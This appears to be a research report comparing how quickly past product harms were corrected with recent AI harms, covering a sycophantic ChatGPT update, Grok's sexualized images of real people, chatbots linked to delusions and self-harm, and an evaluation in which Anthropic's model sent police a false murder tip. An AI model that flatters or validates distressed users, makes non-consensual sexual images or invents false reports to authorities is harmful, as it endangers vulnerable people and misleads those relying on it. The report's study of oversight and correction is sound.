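| Hands-on testing by the company's experts | Some thought the model felt slightly off |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like it |

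A longer user trial could not have caught the problem, because the trial measured how much people liked the model, and flattery raised the score. The experts did notice something, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the numbers looked good, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for the model already discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI had no test for whether a new model followed that rule.

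OpenAI took two days to recognize the fault after the update became public. Late on Sunday, April 27, staff changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany every conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version. The company then promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a launch if the model behaved poorly, even when other measurements looked good.

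This was a best case for learning by doing, because the harm was obvious and reversal was easy. But a short delay to investigate the experts' doubts might have prevented the harm.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

OpenAI could act quickly because ChatGPT runs on computers the company controls. Users send messages to those computers and receive only the answers, so when OpenAI loads a different version of the model, it answers everyone's next message. The full rollback took about 24 hours only because engineers wanted to avoid disrupting the service.

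Some developers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own computer and share copies. The developer can release a better version or remove the original from its website, but it cannot change or delete the copies. It also cannot rely on the model's built-in safeguards, because people can remove many of them by training the model a little further. After OpenAI's rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute observed that nobody could have done the same with an open model.

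In December 2023, Stanford researchers found links to sexual images of children in a dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular downloadable image generator. The AI company Runway removed the model from its page on a major hosting site in August 2024, but people already had copies. In 2025, William Hawkins and colleagues counted nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants that users had adapted to depict particular people, almost all of them women. Users had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times. In May 2025, Civitai, a site that hosted many of them, banned content depicting real people. The ban made new copies harder to find, but the copies people had already downloaded still worked.

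Central control also has disadvantages. It let OpenAI send a faulty update to hundreds of millions of people in two days, whereas someone running a downloaded model would have kept the old version. Researchers can also examine downloaded weights without the developer's permission. But when a harm is discovered after release, the company hosting the model can choose to stop it.

### Sexualized images from Grok

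xAI, the company Elon Musk founded to develop AI, makes Grok and in early 2026 also owned X. Users can address Grok in a public post, attach a photograph and ask for changes, and the altered picture appears in a public reply. The news site 404 Media reported in May 2025 that Grok would undress women this way, according to a citation in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). xAI introduced new image-editing features that December, and on December 31 Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini.

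In the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. *The New York Times* estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the total for men, women and children at about three million (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

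The group's figure of 23,000 sexualized images of children is less certain, because it is extrapolated from 101 such images in a random sample of 20,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 18,000 to 28,000. The group also counted revealing clothing as sexualized, so some of the images may not meet the legal definition of child sexual abuse material.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
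| January 5 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, contacts X |
| January 8 | X limits Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| January 14 | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothing |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| February 3 | Britain's data protection regulator opens its own |

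Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok during the same weeks. The British prime minister's office complained that the first restriction turned unlawful images into "a premium service", but said it proved X could move quickly when it wanted to, according to The Week's *Why X could face UK ban over Grok deepfake nudes*. On January 6, X's head of product had announced the highest engagement in the site's history without mentioning the images. Some victims told Fortune (2026) that X had not answered their reports.

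The restrictions worked only partly. Grok largely stopped putting women in bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and its separate app and website kept making sexual images in private. In Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters tested the chatbot with photographs and told it the subjects had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in the first round and 29 of 43 in the second, according to the security company Malwarebytes. Chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same requests.

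*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) examined about 50,000 public conversations from February and March in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of them, or about 3%, a user asked for a sexualized image of a real person and received one. This figure can't be compared with the January estimates, which counted sexualized images regardless of how they came about, and the researchers had no earlier data. The number of sexualized images appearing publicly had clearly fallen, but nobody has measured how much the abuse declined.

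Nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, so X could have prevented many of them by suspending a few accounts. Stopping the rest with a list of forbidden words would have been harder, because users often asked for a series of small changes, such as a different pose or a more transparent fabric, that each looked harmless.

X refused the researchers' request for official access to its data in late 2025, and they collected the conversations through accounts they set up for the purpose.

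Regulators have moved much more slowly than X. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that Britain's Online Safety Act covers images that users share with one another, but generally not those a chatbot creates in a private conversation without searching the internet. This left another mandate gap, because Ofcom could investigate pictures posted on X but not the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok app. In October Ofcom dropped part of its case after X immediately fixed a fault in its age checks for pornography (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The rest remained open without a finding.

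The European case is also unfinished. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that large platforms must already assess the risks of their services, yet none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok. An EU ban on AI tools that create undressed images of people took effect at the start of December, but Vergnolle doubts that new rules will help if officials do not enforce the old ones. In the United States, a law passed in May 2025 made it a crime to publish such images but gave platforms a year to start removing them on request.

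X's response came two weeks after the outcry began but eight months after the first report in May 2025. Few people were paying attention for most of those eight months.

### Dependence, delusions and self-harm

In March 2023 a Belgian newspaper reported the suicide of a man who had spent six weeks discussing his climate fears with a chatbot. That August the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard warned in a medical journal that chatbots might cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. By mid-2025 newspapers were describing users who, after weeks of conversation, believed they had made great discoveries or awakened a conscious machine.

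In October 2024, Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, filed the first prominent lawsuit. She sued Character.AI, whose users talk to fictional characters, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them and helped him plan his suicide. OpenAI replied that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed on November 6. The plaintiffs accuse the company of releasing GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was "dangerously sycophantic", according to MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025).

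If the plaintiffs are right, the April 2025 rollback fixed only part of the problem, because it restored an earlier version of the same model.

OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users were in crisis in October 2025. It had about 800 million weekly users by then.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of users in a week | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
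| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

Ordinary product tests miss these harms partly because the percentages are so small. A trial with 10,000 users would include about 15 people who showed signs of planning suicide that week. Even if the new model responded badly to all 15, the average satisfaction score would hardly change.

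### What is known about the cause

The estimates do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. More than 1% of American adults make a suicide plan in an ordinary year, and many people in distress will type their thoughts into a chatbot they already use for other things. Some may benefit from doing so. In a 2024 survey of about 1,000 students who used the companion app Replika, 3% said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide, but the survey, like the estimates, had no comparison group.

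An experiment by MIT and OpenAI researchers, published in March 2025, followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. But the researchers had randomly assigned the type of conversation, not the amount of use, so people may have used it more because they were already lonely.

Transcripts show that chatbots have given dangerous replies to vulnerable people. OpenAI admitted that its April 2025 update could validate users' doubts and fuel their anger, and that August it acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Families allege that such replies caused particular deaths or breakdowns, which the company disputes. Nobody has good evidence on whether chatbots have increased suicide or psychosis in the population as a whole. Researchers are about as far along in attributing harms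 to chatbots as they are with social media, but they have a much shorter record to study.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI tried to withdraw GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, when it introduced GPT-5. Many users protested that the new model was cold, and some wrote that they had lost a friend. Within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. It removed the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Given ChatGPT's size, that could still be hundreds of thousands of people, and thousands signed petitions to keep the model.

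The engineering was as easy in August as it had been in April, but some users now depended on the model, and their dependence was one of the harms people were worried about. The model had become entrenched in little more than a year, whereas leaded gasoline took decades. The users' distress was also a legitimate reason for care, just as Justice Breyer had considered smokers' addiction to be.

Character.AI stopped letting minors hold open-ended conversations in November 2025, 13 months after Garcia sued. OpenAI added parental controls and break reminders, and retrained GPT-5 with advice from more than 170 clinicians. It reported that unsatisfactory answers in sensitive conversations fell by 65–80% in its own tests, which did not count people harmed.

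### Why some AI harms were easier to fix

All these companies could change their systems centrally, so reversibility alone does not explain why some harms lasted longer.

| | GPT-4o update | Grok's public images | Dependence, delusions and self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | One screenshot was enough | Anyone on X could see them | Mostly in long private conversations |
| Who bore most of the cost | Users, and OpenAI's reputation | The people in the pictures | Vulnerable users and their families |
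| Link to revenue | Little | More visits and paid subscriptions | Users return to a chatbot that feels like a friend |
| Central reversal | Restore the previous version | Block a type of request | No single version or feature to remove |

How quickly a harm was fixed seems to have depended mostly on how visible it was. Users of the chatbot update that flattered them could recognize the fault themselves and post the evidence within a minute. A person developing a delusion may think the conversation is the best thing that has ever happened to him, and often only relatives who later read the transcript see what went wrong. Visibility may also explain why X left Grok's private app alone in January, even though it could make the same kind of picture.

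Revenue helps explain how thoroughly a company fixes a harm. OpenAI lost almost nothing by withdrawing an update that users mocked. But people also enjoy chatbots for their warmth and agreeableness, and companies have no way to separate the amount that comforts a lonely user from the amount that encourages a delusional one. A company that makes its chatbot less warm and agreeable may lose customers to a competitor, as OpenAI found in August 2025.

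### The states' investigations and lawsuits

Public authorities have begun to give the companies more reason to fix harms. Law360 reports that 44 state attorneys general wrote to technology companies in August 2025, urging them to better protect children who use chatbots. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry the next month, and in October senators introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*. New York's law on companion chatbots took effect that November, and California's took effect in January 2026. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and California's lets people sue over violations.

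On June 12, 2026, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states. eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* reports that the subpoena covers sycophancy, the treatment of minors and how OpenAI keeps people engaged. A subpoena can produce internal records that outside researchers cannot obtain. TNW (2026) reports that courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230 as a defense. That law protects companies from liability for what other people post, but a chatbot writes its own answers.

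Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI that month. On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of advertising ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They allege that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted with or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also claim that OpenAI used sycophancy and imitations of human emotion to make people dependent, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco the same day.

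The states sued under consumer protection laws, so they might win without having to answer the hardest scientific question, which is whether ChatGPT caused any particular death. A claim of deception depends largely on what OpenAI knew and what it told the public.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", although no system could be perfect. The company had introduced a version for teenagers in August. It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry, "not just one company", much as Meta had asked for rules that would bind its rivals. In *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, Levy (2026) reports that OpenAI also argued that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of them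 use it for learning or other practical purposes. As with social media, such averages can hide a few teenagers who talk to it for hours every night, and the lawsuits are about users like these.

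## What separates the quick corrections from the slow ones

The time between a public warning and a correction ranges from a few days for the ChatGPT update that flattered its users to about ninety years for asbestos. Some of the newest harms are still uncorrected.

| Harm | First credible warning | Decisive measurement | Usable authority | Main corrective act | Correction lag | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
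| Leaded gasoline (US) | 1925 | 1979 | 1970, upheld in 1976 | EPA limits, 1973–1986 | 55–61 years | Attribution |
| Tobacco (US) | 1950 | 1964 | 2009 for the product; taxes always possible | Taxes, smoking bans, 1998 settlement | 54 years | Motive |
| Asbestos (US) | 1898 | 1964 | 1970 at work, 2016 for products | Dust limits and lawsuits, 1970s–1980s | About 90 years | Authority |
| Thalidomide (West Germany) | November 1961 | 1962 | November 1961 | End of sales, November 1961 | 9 days | Attribution, before the warning |
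| CFCs | 1974 | 1985 | 1977 in the US, 1987 by treaty | 1987 treaty, tightened in 1990 and 1992 | 22 years | Detection |
| Illegal CFC-11 | 2018 | 2019 | 2010 | Chinese enforcement, 2018–2019 | About 1 year | Detection, before the warning |
| Horizon | 2009 | 2019 | Courts throughout | 2019 judgment, 2024 act | 10–15 years | Attribution |
| Robodebt | January 2017 | September 2019 | Courts throughout | End of averaging, November 2019 | About 3 years | Motive |
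| Social media and teenagers | 2021 | None yet | 2025 in Australia, 2026 in US courts | Meta settlement, 2026 | 5 years, still open | Attribution |
| GPT-4o update | April 2025 | April 2025 | OpenAI's own control | Return to the old version | Days | Detection, before the warning |
| Grok's sexualized images | May 2025 | January 2026 | X's own control | Limits on image editing, January 2026 | 8 months, partial | Motive |
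| Chatbots and delusions | 2023 | None yet | Lawsuits, undecided | None yet | 3 years, still open | Attribution |

### Choosing the dates

The first credible public warnings about the older products were Yandell Henderson's speech on lead, the 1950 studies of smoking, Lucy Deane's factory report, Widukind Lenz's talk to pediatricians, and the 1974 and 2018 papers on CFCs. For the newer products, they were Computer Weekly's article on Horizon, newspaper complaints about Robodebt, Frances Haugen's documents, users' posts about GPT-4o, 404 Media's report on Grok, and Søren Østergaard's article on delusions.

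The decisive measurement is the finding that did most to establish what caused the harm. For lead, it was the study of children's teeth; for tobacco, the Surgeon General's review; for asbestos, Irving Selikoff's count of deaths among insulation workers; and for thalidomide, the end of the epidemic after the drug was withdrawn. For CFCs, it was the Halley Bay ozone record, and for illegal CFC-11, the tracing of emissions to eastern China. For Horizon, it was a judge's ruling; for Robodebt, the government's own legal advice; for GPT-4o, users' screenshots; and for Grok, outside counts of images.

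Authority begins when someone can order the harm to stop and expect the order to hold. The lag ends for tobacco when the smoking rate has halved, and for CFCs when rich countries have stopped most production.

The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons*, the closing chapter of a 2001 study of 14 hazards, also dates the first warning about asbestos to 1898 and the first about CFCs to 1974. But other starting dates are reasonable. Deane was writing about British factories in 1898 and had no figures. An American official could argue for counting from 1964, when Selikoff published figures. American asbestos consumption had fallen by about nine tenths by 1989, so the lag would be 25 years, close to the 22 years for CFCs.

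The correction time for thalidomide rises from nine days to 19 months if we count from the first public reports of nerve damage. It is still one of the quicker corrections, so the contrast between the fastest and slowest cases is more reliable than the ranking of the cases in between.

### Which explanations fit

Scientific certainty does not explain why some harms were corrected faster than others. Chemie Grünenthal, under pressure from officials and the press, withdrew thalidomide before anyone had proved the link, and the EPA limited lead six years before the study of children's teeth. But the American smoking rate took forty years to halve after the Surgeon General's committee had settled the main question.

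The best explanation for the difference is how much the people able to stop a harm stood to lose by stopping it. DuPont earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs, and OpenAI had little to lose by withdrawing its update. The Ethyl Gasoline Corporation and the cigarette companies depended on the products causing harm. The Post Office and the Australian government were not protecting profits, but the Post Office faced claims from thousands of people and the government faced a budget shortfall. This explanation risks being circular, because it is easy to infer a strong motive from a long delay. DuPont's share of revenue is better evidence than most, since anyone could have calculated it before knowing how long the correction took.

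Legal authority matters most when the producer resists. Lead and asbestos persisted partly because no federal agency could restrict them. But the smoking rate halved before the FDA had any power over cigarettes, and British courts had full power throughout the Horizon affair and used it against the victims.

Every completed correction depended on evidence from outside the organization responsible, whether from scientists, users or opposing lawyers. Tobacco shows that such evidence is not enough on its own, and it also tends to arrive late. *How the uneven and sequential production of chemical knowledge shapes chemical regulation* (Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson, 2026) argues that producers generate safety studies early because they need them to sell a chemical, while academics usually investigate once a danger has attracted attention. Regulators therefore make their first decisions mostly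 on the producer's evidence. With PFAS, the long-lasting chemicals in some nonstick pans and firefighting foams, company studies found harm in the 1960s and 1970s, but independent research expanded only after lawsuits in the early 2000s. The argument is conceptual and rests on a few cases, but lead and social media fit it well.

An injury's latency and distinctiveness affect when a warning comes more than how quickly action follows. Among withdrawn weight-loss drugs, the first report of heart damage came a median of 5.5 years after launch and the first report of abuse a median of 15 years after, according to *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*. Mesothelioma is a very distinctive cancer, but recognizing it did not quickly end the use of asbestos. Latency can still weaken the motive to act, because people harmed by today's exposure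 will not fall ill for decades.

The remaining explanations have too many exceptions to decide much:

- Fast spread helped people notice Robodebt sooner than Horizon, but chatbots spread faster than either and the dispute over delusions is still open.
- A few companies dominated the markets for lead additives, cigarettes and CFCs, and only CFCs went fairly quickly.
- Doctors had other sedatives to replace thalidomide, but refiners also had alcohol to replace lead. Andersen and Clubb, in *Understanding and accounting for the costs of inaction*, write that companies passed over less harmful additives because nobody could patent them.
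- Making companies prove safety before sale kept thalidomide off the American market. It prevents exposure, however, and does little for products already on sale. PFAS, for example, were in use before the American chemicals law of 1976, as Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) points out.

The cases suggest that correction comes quickly when outsiders can see the harm and the people able to stop it have little to lose. When those people have a lot to lose, the harm usually continues until a court, an agency or a legislature overrules them. This rule needs testing on other cases, because several other rules would also fit the table. Eight possible causes, each present or absent, can combine in 256 ways, and the table has only twelve rows.

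Minamata disease shows that severe, visible harm can take years to correct, even when it comes from one place. Chisso, Japan's largest chemical manufacturer, discharged methylmercury into Minamata Bay and poisoned people who ate the fish. Officials identified the disease in 1956 and suspected wastewater from Chisso's factory. But Chisso hindered research, and the government put industrial growth first. According to the European Environment Agency, the company used the process that caused the pollution until 1968.

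### The "late lessons" reports

The European Environment Agency's reports of 2001 and 2013 are the largest collection of histories like these. The 2001 report ends with twelve lessons for governments, which fall into three groups:

- Six are about finding harms: admit ignorance, monitor for the long term, look for blind spots, connect separate disciplines, study real conditions of use, and listen to workers and local people.
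- Three are about weighing choices: scrutinize the claimed benefits as well as the risks, compare alternatives, and consider the values of different groups.
- Three are about acting: keep regulators independent, remove institutional obstacles, and avoid "paralysis by analysis", or endless study in place of a decision.

Half the lessons are therefore about knowledge, although the European Environment Agency also found that in many of its cases adequate information existed well before regulators acted. In the mid-1970s, for example, American and British officials had the same evidence that scrapie, a brain disease of sheep, might be linked to a human disease. Only the Americans barred infected animals from human and animal food. In its 2013 conclusions, the agency reported less progress on removing institutional obstacles than on drawing evidence from a wider range of people.

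In the 2013 report, Andersen and Clubb also estimate the cost of delay. They start from estimates that losing one IQ point lowers a person's lifetime income by 2–3%, and put the damage from lead at €1.50 per gram emitted in cities. Gasoline contained about a gram per liter until the 1970s, and they calculate that the damage cost European countries roughly 4–6% of national income every year. The figure excludes heart disease and depends heavily on how much future income counts today. A European study that counted it in full arrived at €5.90 per gram, while an American one that discounted it by 10% a year arrived at eight cents in 1983 prices. Such calculations can still motivate action, and in 1985 one helped persuade the Reagan administration to remove most of the remaining lead from gasoline.

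We can't tell from these histories how often regulators are slow. The editors mostly chose cases in which people had ignored warnings, and the European Environment Agency recruited authors who had already studied those cases extensively. The table has the same weakness because its cases are famous. Nobody writes a history of a factory that quietly replaces a dangerous solvent after one complaint, or of a harm that nobody has noticed.

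### Measuring the delay in larger samples

With medicines, researchers can avoid this problem by counting withdrawals instead of picking examples. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found a median of six years between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal in any country. A quarter of the drugs took 15 years or more. For drugs launched after 1960, the median was three years.

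Drugs whose side effects appeared in the literature sooner after launch did not leave the market any sooner after that first report.

*Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015), an earlier study of 95 drugs withdrawn because of deaths, supports the same conclusion. It found that doctors reported deaths sooner for newer drugs, but that the time from the first reported death to withdrawal had not shortened in sixty years. Of the 81 drugs launched after 1950, 38 had not been withdrawn anywhere two years after the first reported death.

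Some of this delay is reasonable, because a first report often describes a single patient whose illness may have had another cause. The samples include only withdrawn drugs, so they miss dangerous ones still on sale. A drug launched in 2000 could appear in the 2016 study only if it was withdrawn within about 14 years. This makes recent delays look shorter than they are, so the lack of clear improvement is more striking.

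The evidence on industrial chemicals is thinner. Arizona State University's *Study charts chemicals for potential health concerns* describes an analysis of 143,000 research papers. Concern about a chemical typically peaked about 14 years after it first arose, and appropriate action followed at the peak. Counting papers measures attention to a chemical better than exposure to it. According to the Green European Journal, the European Union takes more than two years at best, and more than 22 at worst, to restrict a newly recognized chemical threat.

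### How many alarms were false

If many early warnings are wrong, a long lag may be sensible caution. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the 2013 report, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics had called false alarms. They counted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist.

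Only four of the 88 alleged false alarms were in fact false. In those cases, American officials had prepared for a return of a corn disease in 1971 and an epidemic of swine flu in 1976, required warning labels on saccharin, and been reluctant to allow irradiated food. About a third of the 88 were real dangers, and for another third the evidence was unsettled. In the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had considered only part of the risk, or the action had created a different risk.

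Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their count of four in 88 cases probably makes regulators look better than they are. There was about one false alarm for every seven real dangers, of which there were roughly 29. False alarms are also hard to confirm, because an early ban removes the users whom researchers would have to study to show that a product was safe, so the case could stay in the unsettled group forever.

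The definition also leaves out some harmful mistakes. A small study in 1998 wrongly linked the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine to autism, and vaccination rates in Britain fell. Because no regulator restricted the vaccine, Hansen and Tickner do not count this case.

False alarms can also kill people. The government spent $135 million on swine flu vaccine and immunized 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and some died as a result. The European Environment Agency argues that mistaken precautions usually do less lasting damage than missed dangers. That argument is good for asbestos but much weaker for effective medicines, as the dispute over the drug lag showed.

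### Slower spread and the number of people hurt

A slowdown may reduce harm even if nobody corrects anything faster. Suppose a harmful product gains 2 million users a year until someone stops it in year ten. By then its users have had 100 million person-years of exposure (½ × 2 million × 10²). If it gains users half as fast and is still stopped in year ten, the total is 50 million. This is the strongest argument for slowing down that the cases don't refute, because it doesn't depend on anyone using the extra time well.

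The same formula shows that the date of correction matters even more. Stopping the faster product in year five instead of year ten cuts exposure to 25 million person-years, because each year of delay adds new users and prolongs the exposure of existing ones.

However, slower spread can also delay the discovery of a harm. If people notice the harm only after 100 million person-years of use, the slower product takes about 14 years to reach that point and has done just as much damage by then. This delay is most likely with rare side effects. Onakpoya and colleagues suggest that doctors now report drug deaths sooner partly because more patients take each new drug. Slower spread delays the discovery of lung cancer much less, because the disease takes a long time to develop. In both cases, slower growth reduces the harm done between the warning and the correction.

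Rapid technological change can also delay correction. The European Environment Agency notes that by the time researchers have confirmed a harm, the technology has often changed, and its makers can claim that the current version is safe. Asbestos companies could say this after each improvement in factory ventilation, and an AI company can say it about each new model.

### What entrenchment adds to the cost of waiting

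Extra years help less if a company spends them making its product harder to remove. In *Environmental Policy Making*, Harris describes this as a game between regulators and industry. In the late 1970s, American carmakers planned to switch a quarter of their passenger cars to diesel. Diesel exhaust caused mutations in laboratory tests, but there was little evidence on whether it caused cancer in people, and better studies would take about five years.

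The scientifically cautious choice was to wait for the studies. But the carmakers would have needed to invest $3–4 billion in diesel engines, and once they had spent it, strict limits might have cost too much to impose. That gave them a reason to invest quickly. The EPA set a moderate limit on soot without waiting. Few Americans turned out to want diesel cars, so the episode does not show how the conflict between the carmakers and the EPA would have ended.

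Harris, an economist and physician, recommends small early steps that are easy to reverse, such as labels, fees or limits on use. Regulators can also learn from these steps what compliance really costs. A delay before companies have built their factories is therefore more useful than one of the same length afterwards. Users can become entrenched too, as OpenAI discovered when it first tried to retire GPT-4o.

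### The missing comparison

We can't rerun history with a different pace of technological change, so the nearest substitute is to compare places that had the same product and the same evidence. Of the 462 withdrawn medicines, 39% left the market in only one country and 9% left it worldwide. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952. Norway and Sweden withdrew it in 1974, and Sweden allowed it again in 1995 before withdrawing it a second time in 1999. Other countries kept it on sale with new warnings.

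Such differences are good evidence that institutions affect the lag, although some have other explanations, such as a side effect that is more common in one population. They provide little evidence about whether the speed of adoption also affects it. Testing that would require two countries with similar regulators, one that adopted a product quickly and one that adopted it slowly, and none of these cases includes such a pair.

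## What correcting AI harms would need besides time

OpenAI took only days to withdraw an update that made its chatbot flatter users, because anyone could see the fault and the company lost little by fixing it. Most AI harms are harder to see or more expensive to stop. For those, extra time helps only if outsiders can measure the harm, someone has a reason to stop it, and someone has the legal power to order it stopped. By late 2026, governments and companies had begun to put all three in place, but mainly for catastrophes, not for most of the harms people already complain about.

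### Incident reports

Developers usually learn of an AI system's failures before anyone else, so the European Union, California and New York have passed laws requiring them to report serious ones.

| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Deaths, serious harm to health, property or basic rights, disruption of critical infrastructure | 2–15 days, depending on the harm | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
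| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | "Critical safety incidents" | 72 hours | January 2027 |

The EU's reporting deadlines come from a voluntary code of practice, while the AI Act itself only requires reports "without undue delay". California's deadlines are set by statute, which CounselStack reproduces. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the act's deadline is much shorter than California's.

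The American laws set a high threshold. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a catastrophic risk that comes true and a loss of control over a model that results in death or injury. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would probably not qualify, and neither would Grok's sexualized pictures. The EU's definition covers a single death if an AI system led to it directly or indirectly, but the developer must first accept the connection, which is the point in dispute in the chatbot lawsuits.

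Members of the public can also report incidents in California and New York. A state office could notice when many people describe the same problem, which the Post Office failed to do with complaints about Horizon. But outsiders will see little of this information. Sidley, another law firm, notes that California exempts the reports from its public records law.

California's deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and discovery can take much longer than 15 days. *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (Lund, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder on July 18, 2026. *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* (PhillyVoice, 2026) explains that the model had instructions to invent and carry out sample tasks for randomly chosen web pages, one of which belonged to the police.

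Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that it took two months to detect and disclose an Anthropic model's false tip about a homicide case. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the delay "unacceptable", according to PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026). Nobody was hurt, so California's law would probably not have required a report. After investigating this and similar incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Detection was by far the slowest step, even though the company had the records of what its model had done.

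### Evaluators inside the companies

An incident report contains only what a company has noticed. An embedded evaluator is an outside researcher who works inside the company, with access to its data and staff, and can look for problems the company has missed or played down.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, worked inside Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and took no payment. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing.

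METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear answers. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how researchers analyze the scores, and falls to 1.4 times when they include other companies' models. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

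Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

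A British House of Commons committee then asked for the full report. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White, 2026). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11 and argued that protecting trade secrets from rivals was no reason to withhold the evidence from a parliamentary committee (Byrne, 2026).

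The arrangement still revealed information missing from Anthropic's own publications. The company's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version the company thought it could plausibly be more than double, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators there. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that July's models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

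METR was more independent than the Bureau of Mines was in 1924, when Ethyl could approve the bureau's papers before publication. METR published its own conclusions and could disclose that Anthropic had made cuts. But like the academics who studied Facebook with Meta's help, METR was working at the company's invitation. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. No law required the company to submit it.

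### Liability and insurance

Lawsuits give a company a reason to prevent harm if victims can identify the cause and prove it. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software sold from December 9, 2026, and counts medically recognized psychological damage as an injury. It also makes proof easier, because a court can presume that a product was defective if the company withholds relevant evidence. A similar rule would have helped the subpostmasters, whose accusers held the records of Horizon's errors.

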